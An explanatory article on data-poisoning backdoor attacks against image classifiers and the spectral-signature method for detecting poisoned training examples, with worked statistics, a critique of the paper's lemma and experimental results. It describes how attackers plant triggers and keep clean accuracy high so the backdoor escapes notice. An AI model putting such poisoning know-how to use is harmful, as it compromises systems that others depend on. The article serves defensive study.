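# Spectral signatures and label-consistent backdoor attacks: the MIT work on detecting poisoned training data

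## What is a backdoor attack, and what can a defender look for?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker chose in advance. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "bird" or "cat", and the trigger is something small, like a sticker or a few altered pixels. Whenever the trigger appears, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, called the target label, whatever else the picture shows. The attacker often needs no access to the model and can instead slip doctored examples into the data that someone else uses to train it.

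Aleksander Mądry of MIT co-wrote one paper on defending against backdoor attacks and another on carrying them out. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposes finding the doctored examples by a statistical trace they leave inside the trained network. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) shows how to make doctored examples that a person looking through the data would accept as correct.

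### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the altered data. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match the labels. Only the square distinguished the copies from ordinary stop signs, so the network learned to associate the square with the speed-limit label. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed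 it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker has two aims here: normal accuracy on clean inputs, and control over inputs with the trigger. Normal accuracy is what makes the attack hard to notice. People test a classifier on pictures they have held back from training, none of those pictures contains the trigger, and the test comes out fine. (The average does hide something in this case. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a user who checked class by class might have wondered why.)

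Older kinds of data poisoning try to make a model worse overall, which ordinary testing reveals. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model err, and they require no tampering with training. Gu and colleagues describe them as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is added by an attacker.

Gu and colleagues, at New York University, posted their work in August 2017. That December, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported backdoors in face-recognition systems. One of the triggers was a pair of reading glasses. Different people could wear the same pair, and the system would identify each of them as the person the attacker had picked. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, credits the New York group with the first backdoor poisoning attack and treats the December paper as concurrent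 work.

### Who controls the data, and who controls the training

Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains the network. A user has a cloud service train a network, or downloads a ready-made one, and receives a network that passes an accuracy check. The attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data, change the learning algorithm's settings, or even write the weights by hand.

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an insider or intruder in a company's data-collection team, who can only add examples to the training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of around 600,000 made a trigger pattern work more than 90% of the time. Five were enough when the attacker wanted only one particular picture and its near-copies to trigger the backdoor.

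Both MIT papers assume an attacker who can alter the training data, but the user does the training. The attacker also knows the network's architecture and the training procedure. Turner and colleagues argue that assuming this knowledge is realistic because most people use the same standard architectures and methods. They also tested an attacker with only approximate knowledge of the model and data, and the attack was weaker but still worked.

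What a defender can inspect depends on who trains the model. If the attacker only supplies data, the defender has the full training set and the trained network, and can check each example. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target label, or whether the data is poisoned at all. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned examples, still assumes this setting, plus a small set of examples known to be clean. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also assumes a trusted clean set. The spectral method doesn't need a clean set, but it does need an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

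*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) lists two kinds of attacker as realistic. One uploads a poisoned dataset to GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to use it. The other trains a model for a victim who lacks the computing power. An attacker who only supplies data has to keep the amount of poison small to avoid alerting the person building the model, and most earlier work therefore assumed 5% or less, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. An attacker who trains the model could poison the entire training set, so a defence that works against small amounts of poison may not work against them.

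### Measuring success and counting poison

The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs from other classes that the model gives the target label once the trigger is added. Turner and colleagues write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the trained model, T is the operation that adds the trigger to an input x, y is the true label and t the target label. The condition y ≠ t leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. A low rate is good for the defender.

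Attack success rates are harder to compare for two reasons. First, Tran and colleagues measured success on 1,000 triggered test images from a single class, such as planes that the attacker wants the network to call birds, so their percentages are not quite comparable to a rate over all the other classes. Second, a network without a backdoor can still give triggered images the target label. One that they trained on clean data did so for 8% of the images in one triggered test set, presumably because it already confused the original class with the target class.

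The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. It is easy to misread by a factor of ten, because some figures are a share of one class and others a share of the whole training set. Both MIT papers use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. The label-consistent attack, in its full form, works once the attacker has poisoned about 300 images, which is 6% of one class or 0.6% of the training set. Turner and colleagues count by class in their main text and by training set in an appendix, so the same 75 images appear as 1.5% in the main text and 0.15% in the appendix.

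Tran and colleagues also count by class, so 5% means 250 images. They add these to the 5,000 clean images instead of altering existing ones, so the poisoned images make up slightly less than 5% of all the images with the target label. The share of the class is what matters for a filter that examines one class at a time, as theirs does. Someone checking images at random from the whole dataset would need to know the share of the whole dataset instead, and with 300 poisoned images would find one roughly once in every 167 pictures.

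In the face-recognition attack, the 50 poisoned pictures made up less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the training set. Each class contained only one person's photographs, so the poisoned pictures must have made up a far larger share of the target class.

### Where a defender can look

A defender who has only the finished model can search its weights for statistical oddities, or try to work backwards to a trigger that would change its answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a multi-year programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concentrated on these two approaches because its managers reasoned that organisations often take models from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data. Its initial scope did not include searching for poisoned data. NIST also lists certified defences, some of which train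 many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so that a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes.

For a defender who has the training data, the most obvious sign of an attack is a wrong label. In a mislabelled attack like the one on stop signs, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of other classes and gives them the target label. Anyone who looked at a plane labelled "bird" would notice the error, but nobody checks 50,000 pictures by hand, so Turner and colleagues tried a rough way of choosing which to inspect. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, ran it over a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, and ranked the images by how poorly its predictions matched their labels. Around 20 of the worst 300 were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

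A defender can also look for a less obvious clue inside the network, in how it represents each picture. A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of numbers that a late layer computes is the picture's learned representation. It retains little of the raw pixel pattern and consists roughly of whatever helps to tell the classes apart. In a mislabelled attack, the trigger helps a great deal because it is the only reliable sign of a poisoned picture's label. The representations of poisoned pictures should therefore share something that those of clean pictures lack.

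To see how a defender might find that common element without knowing what it is, suppose a representation had just two numbers instead of many, so that every picture in a class could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. The mean is the centre of the cloud of dots. The covariance describes the cloud's shape by measuring how widely the dots scatter along each axis and whether their positions on the two axes vary together. The defender can use it to calculate the scatter along any line through the centre. The line with the most scatter is the direction of greatest variation, or top direction. For a cigar-shaped cloud, this is the long axis.

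Suppose 95 clean dots form a round cloud whose variance, the average squared distance from the centre along a line, is 1 in every direction. Five poisoned dots form a similar small cloud ten units to the east. They shift the overall centre by only half a unit, but they raise the variance along the east–west line from 1 to 5.75 (1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10²), while the north–south variance stays at 1. The direction of greatest variance now runs through the poisoned dots. A defender can compute this direction without knowing which dots are poisoned, then measure how far each dot lies from the centre along it. Most of the clean dots will be within two or three units, and the poisoned ones will be about 9.5 units away, give or take their own scatter.

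This could fail if the clean dots in the same picture had a north–south variance of 9. The top direction would stay north–south, and the five poisoned dots would look ordinary along that line.

### The two papers and what they set out to do

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry posted their paper in November 2018 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They wrote that no effective defence against these attacks was known at the time. They aimed to show that all the backdoor attacks then known leave a trace in the covariance of the learned representations, and that a defender can use this trace to remove the poisoned examples and train again. They called the trace a spectral signature, because mathematicians call the amounts of variation along a covariance's main directions its spectrum. They also saw the signature as an obstacle for future attackers,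 who would have to find a way to plant a backdoor without leaving one.

In "Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks" (December 2019), first titled "Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks", Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Mądry asked whether a backdoor attack can succeed when every poisoned picture looks correctly labelled to a person. Adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures does very little by itself, so they first made the pictures harder for a network to recognise. Turner gave the same motive for using plausible labels in his 2019 MIT master's thesis, which Mądry supervised. He argued that once even a rudimentary filter flags a mislabelled picture, the attack is likely to raise suspicion. He also proposed a defence, a training method adapted from differential privacy that keeps a model from relying heavily on features found in only a few examples.

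Turner and colleagues designed the label-consistent attack to pass human inspection, not to evade the spectral filter, though the order of publication and the shared author might suggest otherwise. They report no test against the spectral filter in their main text or appendices. The only screening they tried was the rough ranking described above, followed by an inspection of the worst-ranked poisoned images, and they found none from their own attack that was clearly mislabelled. They say only that the spectral method and similar defences lack formal guarantees, and that it is unclear whether these would withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

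Correct labels may not help an attacker evade the spectral filter. The filter searches for a group of examples within a class that share a strong signal in the learned representation, whether or not their labels are correct. The label-consistent attack works by making the network rely on the trigger, which could produce such a signal.

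## How does the spectral method pick out poisoned examples?

The spectral method uses a backdoored network to find the examples that gave it the backdoor. Tran and colleagues set it out as an algorithm, in which the defender takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take all the examples with one label, say "bird", run them through the trained network and record the learned representation R(xᵢ) of each.
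3. Average these to get the class mean R̂, and subtract it from every representation. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M, which has n rows for the n examples and d columns for the d numbers in a representation.
4. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction v, of length 1, along which the rows vary most.
5. Give each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks possible.
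7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from random weights on what remains.

The singular vector v in step 4 is the direction in which the class varies most, and the dot product in step 5 measures how far an example lies from the class mean along v. Squaring the dot product discards its sign, which is arbitrary because v and −v are equally good answers to step 4. The average outlier score in a class equals the class's variance along v, so a few examples with very large scores may be why the class varies most in that direction.

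The defender takes one class at a time because, across the whole dataset, the directions of greatest variation would mostly be those that separate classes, such as planes from frogs, since the network learned to separate them. Among examples that all have the label "bird", there is less other variation to obscure the trigger's effect. The final training run starts from random weights because the first network already contains the backdoor, and deleting data does not change its weights.

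The singular value decomposition, the standard calculation that yields v, takes up a small part of the total computing time, though a conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper wondered whether it would be too slow for large datasets. The defender needs only the top direction, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025), a set of course notes on statistics with corrupted data, gives a method that approximates it in time roughly proportional to the number of entries in M. Training the network twice takes far longer. The procedure can also be applied beyond images, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) restates it for models of program code.

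### Guessing how much poison there is

The defender has to supply the upper limit in step 6, and the algorithm does not check it. Suppose a class has 5,500 images and the defender allows for 500 poisoned ones. The filter removes the 750 images with the highest scores. If 500 are poisoned, at least 250 of the removed images are clean. The filter removes the extra images because some clean images may score higher than some poisoned ones. If 1,000 are poisoned, at least 250 of them stay in the data, even if every poisoned image scores higher than every clean one.

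Since the defender doesn't know the target label, the filter removes the same number of images from every class. On CIFAR-10, with an assumed limit of 500 poisoned images per class, it removes 750 from each class, or 7,500 of the 50,000 training images in total. If nobody poisoned the data, the defender loses 15% of a clean training set. The removed images are the ones furthest out along their class's main direction of variation, and a network might learn more from an unusual bird than from another typical one.

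Another reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper complained that they had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the filter. The reviewer also worried about classes with natural subgroups, such as a "mammal" class made up of bears, dogs and cats. The published paper includes a test on a class that merges cats and dogs, but none on harmless outliers.

Some users rely on a default for the limit. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used what it describes as the method's default, a cut-off at the 85th percentile of the scores. This selects 135 images in a class where 100 are poisoned, which is a reasonable margin. The *art.defences.detector.poison* module in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, assumes a poisoned share of 33% unless the user changes it, and it keeps the multiplier of 1.5. With these defaults, it marks about half of the data as suspect (33%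 × 1.5).

The statistical method behind the filter includes a test for when to stop. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) explains that if a few outliers have noticeably shifted the average of otherwise well-behaved data, they must also have enlarged the variance in some direction, which points towards them. So if no direction has an unusually large variance, the outliers cannot have shifted the average by much. The filtering algorithm in the next lecture uses the same squared projection as a score, but it first checks the largest variance and stops if this is below a fixed constant. Otherwise it reduces each example's weight in proportion to its score, finds the new top direction and repeats. On clean data it would stop at once and remove nothing, whereas the algorithm of Tran and colleagues makes a single pass and always removes its quota.

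A defender can't use the stopping rule as it stands, because it depends on knowing how much clean data varies. For the bird class in one experiment, Tran and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the centred representations rose from 1,194 for the clean birds alone to 1,613 once they added poisoned planes. For the cat class, adding poisoned cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. A defender sees only the second number in each pair and can't tell that the clean class would have given a lower one.

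The older algorithm's task is also easier because it only has to estimate an average. It can leave outliers in the data as long as they barely shift that average, whereas any poisoned examples the spectral method misses may still plant a backdoor.

### An example with two numbers, and then with 64

Suppose again that each learned representation consists of two numbers, plotted on axes A and B. The clean examples of a class have a variance of 4 along A, due to some natural difference such as whether a bird is sitting or flying, and a variance of 1 along B. The poisoned examples, which make up 10% of the class, have the same spread, but the trigger shifts their centre by 6 units along B.

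Along A nothing changes, and the variance stays at 4. Along B, the variance becomes

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24.

B is now narrowly the top direction. The overall mean has moved 0.6 units towards the poisoned examples, so the clean centre is 0.6 units from it on one side and the poisoned centre is 5.4 units from it on the other. A group's average outlier score is the squared distance from its centre to the overall mean, plus the group's variance. That gives 0.6² + 1 ≈ 1.4 for clean examples and 5.4² + 1 ≈ 30 for poisoned ones. If the class has 1,000 examples and both groups follow a bell curve, removing the 150 with the highest scores takes out essentially all 100 poisoned examples and 50 of the 900 clean ones.

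This result depends on 4.24 being larger than 4. If the shift were 5 units, the variance along B would be only 3.25, so A would remain the top direction and both groups would have an average score of 4. A smaller poisoned share can have the same effect.

When each representation has only two numbers, a defender could do almost as well by measuring each example's distance from the centre, regardless of direction. Real representations have many more numbers. Suppose there are 62 further directions, each with a variance of 3 that has nothing to do with the trigger. B is still the top direction, but the average squared distance from the centre is now about 191 for clean examples and 220 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of roughly 34 within each group. The unrelated variation makes the groups overlap heavily, even though the trigger's effect is as large as before.

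A random direction works even worse. In 64 dimensions, it typically captures about one eighth of a shift, because the squared cosine of the angle between the two averages 1/64. The 6-unit shift therefore shrinks to about 0.75 units, which is less than the scatter of about 1.7.

Tran and colleagues saw both effects in real representations. They plotted 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones by the length of the representation vector and by its projections onto a random direction and the top direction. The groups overlapped heavily in length, and the random direction did not separate them well enough either. The top direction separated them clearly.

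### Why training should amplify the trigger

Tran and colleagues could not detect the poisoned examples when they ran the filter on raw pixels. Training normally applies random flips and shifts to the images, which would move the trigger around, but the filter failed even with these turned off.

In raw pixels, ordinary differences in brightness can hide a small trigger. As a rough example, suppose the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class differ in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels, so brightness produces a variance of about 31 (3,072 × 0.1²) along the direction in which all the pixels brighten together. A single-pixel trigger changes three numbers by at most 1 each. If 10% of the pictures in the class are poisoned, the trigger adds at most 0.27 (0.1 × 0.9 × 3) to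 the variance in any direction, which is less than a hundredth of the variance from brightness.

Training changes this balance, because the learned representation keeps mainly what helps to predict the label, and the trigger predicts the label far better than overall brightness does. A plane with the trigger also still has wings, an engine and a tail fin, which all count towards "plane", so to fit the label "bird" the network has to give the trigger enough influence to outweigh them. Tran and colleagues offer a version of this argument as intuition and do not prove that training must behave this way.

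Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out the mathematics for a very small model. It is a single artificial neuron with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term of the neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs. The second depends on the input's position along one direction, u, which acts as the neuron's learned feature. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction ε of one class and flips the labels of those examples. If u stays fixed at a random direction in a high-dimensional space, it is almost perpendicular to the trigger, and training gives the feature almost no weight. The neuron can then respond to the trigger only through the weighted sum, and the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as 1/√ε as ε falls. If u points towards the trigger instead, the strength needed grows only as 1/ε^(1/4). With a hundredth as many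 poisoned examples, the trigger would need to be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

For the exact analysis, Seddik and Seddik set u to the best direction for detecting the trigger. This choice can't show that training finds that direction, but they also trained all the neuron's parameters together, and the overlap between u and the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum. In tests on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, attacks on networks that could change their features worked with a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with frozen features, at every poisoned share. Seddik and Seddik study how little an attack needs to succeed and don't test the spectral filter. Their results support the first half of the filter's rationale, that training turns a network's features towards the trigger, but leave open whether the trigger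 then dominates the variation within a class.

Evidence about how quickly networks learn poisoned examples is more mixed. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that in most cases a network's error fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. It suggests that this happens because poisoned examples all push the network towards the same label, so their effects on the weights add up, while clean examples push towards many different labels. The exceptions were with BadNets, which uses a fixed patch like the yellow square on the stop sign. Networks sometimes learned its poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones, though they eventually learned the backdoor well. Tran and colleagues used similar small, fixed marks as triggers, so quick learning can't fully explain why their poisoned examples stand out. The filter needs the trigger to be prominent only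 once training has finished.

### Which layer to look in

The defender has to choose which layer of the network to take representations from. Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a standard image network built from blocks called residual units, and chose the second-to-last unit because it let them remove the most poisoned images on average. They could make that comparison because they had planted the poison themselves. A real defender couldn't, but the choice may not need to be exact, since Tran and colleagues report that many of the later layers worked.

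*On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes work on an improved spectral filter, describes how the chosen layer can be too early or too late. In a layer that is too early, the network has not yet computed the features that would identify the poisoned examples. In a layer that is too late, it has mixed the directions that distinguish the poison with those it uses to classify ordinary pictures. The problem with late layers makes sense because the network's final answer is "bird" for both a poisoned plane and a real bird, so the last layers don't have to keep the two apart to produce it.

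*FLARE* (2024) disputes that any single layer is reliable. It compared shallow, middle and deep layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned, using BadNets and WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. Poisoned and clean examples did not consistently separate in any particular layer. The evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce a representation to two dimensions and preserve mainly which examples are close neighbours. The plots are a reason not to trust a single layer by default, but they are weaker evidence against the spectral filter than a test of its own scores would be, because two groups could look mixed in such a plot and still differ along one direction.

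### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the top direction is sure to separate the groups. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. The class as a whole is the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and is below one half. Let μ_F be its mean and v its top direction. D and W are *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a threshold t > 0 for which

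Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t ] < ε for X drawn from D, and

Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t ] < ε for X drawn from W.

The angle brackets denote the projection onto v, so its absolute value is the square root of the outlier score. In words, fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

Tran and colleagues write that removing the top ε fraction of examples would then be essentially guaranteed to remove all the poison, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. In a class of 5,000 with 500 poisoned examples, almost 450 of the 4,500 clean ones could lie beyond the threshold, and they could all score higher than every poisoned example. Removing the top 500 might then catch only about 50 poisoned examples, and removing the top 750, as the algorithm does, about 300. To be sure of removing every poisoned example beyond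 the threshold, a defender would have to remove nearly twice as many examples as were poisoned, and up to 50 poisoned examples could still remain within the threshold. Results on real data will usually be better, because clean examples that far out are rare when the groups have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

Their Lemma 3.1 says how far apart the groups have to be. Suppose that neither D nor W has a variance above σ² in any direction, and write Δ = μ_D − μ_W for the difference between the means. If

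‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then D and W are ε-spectrally separable.

The proof starts from an identity for the covariance of a mixture:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the scatter within each group. The last term is the extra variance from having two centres instead of one, and it acts only along the line between them. It adds ε(1 − ε)⟨u, Δ⟩² to the variance along any unit vector u, which gives the 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² in the example.

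The measurements on birds and planes fit this explanation well. After the poisoned planes were added, the second and third singular values were 1,207 and 1,130, close to the first and second values for clean birds, 1,194 and 1,116. The poison had in effect added one new direction with a larger singular value than the existing ones and left the rest roughly unchanged.

The next step shows that v must point largely along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩², because the scatter within the groups contributes no more than σ². Putting these together gives

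⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

When ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and so at least 4σ²/ε. The two centres are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own centre along v. If the two centres are 2σ/√ε apart along v, a threshold halfway between them therefore separates all but at most a fraction ε of each group.

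The printed proof has a slip at this point. The outlier score measures distance from the common mean μ_F, which is itself slightly displaced towards the poison. Writing g for the gap between the centres along v, the clean centre is εg from the common mean and the poisoned centre is (1 − ε)g from it on the other side. The difference between these distances is (1 − 2ε)g, and the proof of the supporting Lemma 3.2 uses g. With the factor restored, the argument needs

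‖Δ‖² ≥ (σ²/ε) × [4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε)].

At ε = 10% the expression in square brackets is about 7.4, so the constant 6 is slightly too small. At 5% it is just under 6, and below that the printed constant is more than enough. (Lemma 3.3, which bounds the gap, also has an inexact constant. It states ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ 2σ²/ε, but its proof gives the 4σ²/ε that the last step requires.) Tran and colleagues say that their constants are somewhat arbitrary and that they made no effort to optimise them. For small ε, the distance still has to grow as σ/√ε. As ε approaches one half, the corrected requirement grows without limit, because at one half the two groups are equally far from the common mean on opposite sides and a squared distance can't tell them apart.

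| Poisoned share of the class (ε) | Poisoned images in a class of 5,000 | Distance between means, Lemma 3.1 as printed | Distance with the missing factor restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ | 8.6σ |
| 5% | 250 | 11.0σ | 10.9σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5σ | 22.7σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77.5σ | 70.8σ |

As the share of poisoned examples shrinks, they must lie further out to produce the same variance, and the required distance grows quickly. The lemma describes distributions, which in effect assumes an unlimited supply of examples. For a real dataset, Tran and colleagues give a version that replaces 6 with 10, requires ε to be below one quarter and holds with a probability of at least 90%. The number of examples n must grow in proportion to (d log n)/ε, so a smaller poisoned share also requires a larger class.

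In the networks that Tran and colleagues trained, the poisoned and clean examples seem to have been closer together than the lemma requires. Adding the poisoned planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them alongside 5,000 clean birds, as in the plots described above, the poisoned mean was about 68 units from the clean one (6.2 × 11). The standard deviation (σ) of the clean birds along their top direction was about 17 (1,194/√5,000), so the two means were about 4σ apart. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for the cars labeled "cat". The lemma as printed requires 8.1σ at that poisoned share, but the filter removed nearly all the poison in both cases.

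The filter also works in the two-dimensional example, even though the largest clean standard deviation is 2 and the shift of 6 is therefore only 3σ. The lemma requires a larger distance because it covers the worst case, in which the clean examples vary as much along the trigger's direction as along any other and have as many far outliers as Chebyshev's inequality permits. When the clean examples vary little along the trigger's direction, as they do along B, a much smaller distance is enough, as long as it still makes that direction the top one.

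## How well did the spectral method work when it was first tested?

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, and in most runs it removed all or nearly all of the poison. They ran mislabelled attacks on eight pairs of classes, such as planes labelled "bird" and ships labelled "frog", choosing four pairs by hand and four at random. The trigger was an X, an L or a single pixel, usually in a random place and colour. They picked two of the single-pixel triggers by hand to look natural. A grey pixel on a plane picture could pass for cloud, and a brown one on a car for dirt.

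The MIT researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class, trained a ResNet, ran the filter, and then trained a second network from scratch. They tested the second network on the 10,000 ordinary test images and on 1,000 images with the trigger. The full results cover 36 runs, with 18 triggers each tested at both amounts of poison. The paper uses the same symbol for the number of poisoned images and for the upper limit on that number, which the defender has to guess, so the researchers presumably gave the filter the correct number each time.

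| Poisoned class and target | Poisoned images | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a cleanly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes as "bird", same trigger | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horses as "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
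| Dogs as "cat" | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The run with horses is typical. With 250 poisoned images per run, the filter removed all of them in nine of the 18 runs and all but one in four more. With 500 per run, it removed all of them in 11 runs and never left more than seven. Over all the runs, it missed 116 of 4,500 poisoned images when each run had 250, and 19 of 9,000 when each had 500.

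The last column shows that a cleanly trained network has almost the same rate, so 8.3% is not a sign that the backdoor partly survived. (The images are probably dogs, though the paper's text lists this pair the other way round, with "dog" as the target.) Tran and colleagues write that filtering brought the rate to within 1% of the clean network's. One of the 36 runs missed that mark, with 2.6% against 1.1%, a difference of only 15 pictures out of 1,000.

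In the hardest case, 57 of the 250 poisoned planes stayed in the data after filtering. With a limit of 250, the filter removes 375 images from the class, so it must have removed 193 poisoned planes and 182 real birds. Removing 375 images at random would have caught about 18 poisoned planes. The second network was still safe because 57 images were too few to plant this backdoor again.

The filter did worst where the backdoor was weak. In six of the runs with 250 poisoned images, attack success before filtering was below 90%, and in five of those six the filter left at least seven poisoned images. In the other twelve, attack success was above 95% and the filter left at most one. This fits the idea that a network that relies heavily on the trigger also represents it strongly. Tran and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random triggers and report similar results, but only for runs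 in which attack success had reached roughly 90% or more.

Filtering barely affected accuracy on clean images. After the runs with 500 poisoned images, the retrained networks scored between 92.4% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for the network trained on clean data. If Tran and colleagues filtered every class, as their algorithm specifies, they removed about 15% of the training data, most of it harmless.

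The MIT researchers repeated the 18 attacks on a VGG network, an older design with a simpler stack of layers. They report only the runs with 500 poisoned images, because 250 were often too few to install the backdoor. The filter removed all the poisoned images in 13 runs, but left 23 and 12 in the two worst. For those two runs, the reported accuracy and attack success after retraining match, to the last decimal, the figures for the corresponding ResNet runs with 250 poisoned images. That looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how well the retrained VGG networks did in the two runs where the most poison remained.

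### The measurements and the theorem

Tran and colleagues published measurements for two attacks, in which the poison raised the largest singular value by 35% for the bird class and 85% for the cat class. The poison moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19 units but barely changed the mean's length, from 78.75 to 78.86, so the shift was almost perpendicular to the original mean. The mean of the cat class moved by 7.34 units.

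Tran and colleagues take these numbers as a sign that the filter should succeed, but they don't compare them with their own lemma, which requires the planes to be about twice as far from the birds as they were. The method therefore worked without a guarantee from the theory. Assuming 500 poisoned images (ε = 1/11), the squared distance is about 4,600. The clean birds' variance along their top direction is 1,194² / 5,000, or about 285, so the lemma requires a squared distance of 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800. For the cars and cats, the squared distance is about 6,500 and the requirement is about 13,600. The requirements may be higher, since the lemma's variance term, σ², also has to cover the scatter of the poisoned images, which the team doesn't report. The version of the lemma for finite datasets uses 10 in place of 6, which raises the requirement for the birds to about 31,400.

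The paper is unclear about which matrix the singular values belong to. Its text refers to the matrix of centred representations, which is the reading used above, but the table's caption refers to the covariance matrix. If the caption is right, 1,194 is already a variance, and the lemma would require 6 × 1,194 × 11, or about 78,800. The conclusion would be the same, but the gap would be wider.

The first reading is almost certainly right, though. By the identity for the covariance of a mixture, the distance between cats and poisoned cars adds ε(1 − ε) × 6,500, or about 540, to the variance. On the first reading the top variance after poisoning is 1,884² / 5,500, or about 645, which leaves a plausible 105 or so for ordinary scatter. On the second it rises from 1,017 to 1,884, far more than 540, and the poisoned cars would have to vary over four times as much as the clean cats to account for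 the rest. (If the covariance were a plain sum, not divided by the number of images, the lemma's condition would hold easily. But then the poison would have raised the largest value by more than two million.)

The table doesn't give the number of poisoned images, but the same check determines it. There can't have been 250, because the distance between birds and planes would then have added about 770 to the variance, while the total measured along any direction would have been at most about 500.

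The filter succeeded because the clean and poisoned groups were far apart relative to the scatter within them. For the birds, the top variance after poisoning was about 473, and the distance between the group means accounts for 384 of it along the line joining them. That leaves at most 90 for the scatter within the groups along that line, compared with 285 for clean birds along their own top direction. The two means were therefore at least seven within-group standard deviations apart along the line joining them.

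However, the margin was thin. If only 250 planes had been added at the same distance, they would have contributed about 210, or 300 at most with the scatter. The clean birds' own top direction would have had about 270, so the two would have been close to tied. The run that left 57 planes in the data probably used this same trigger.

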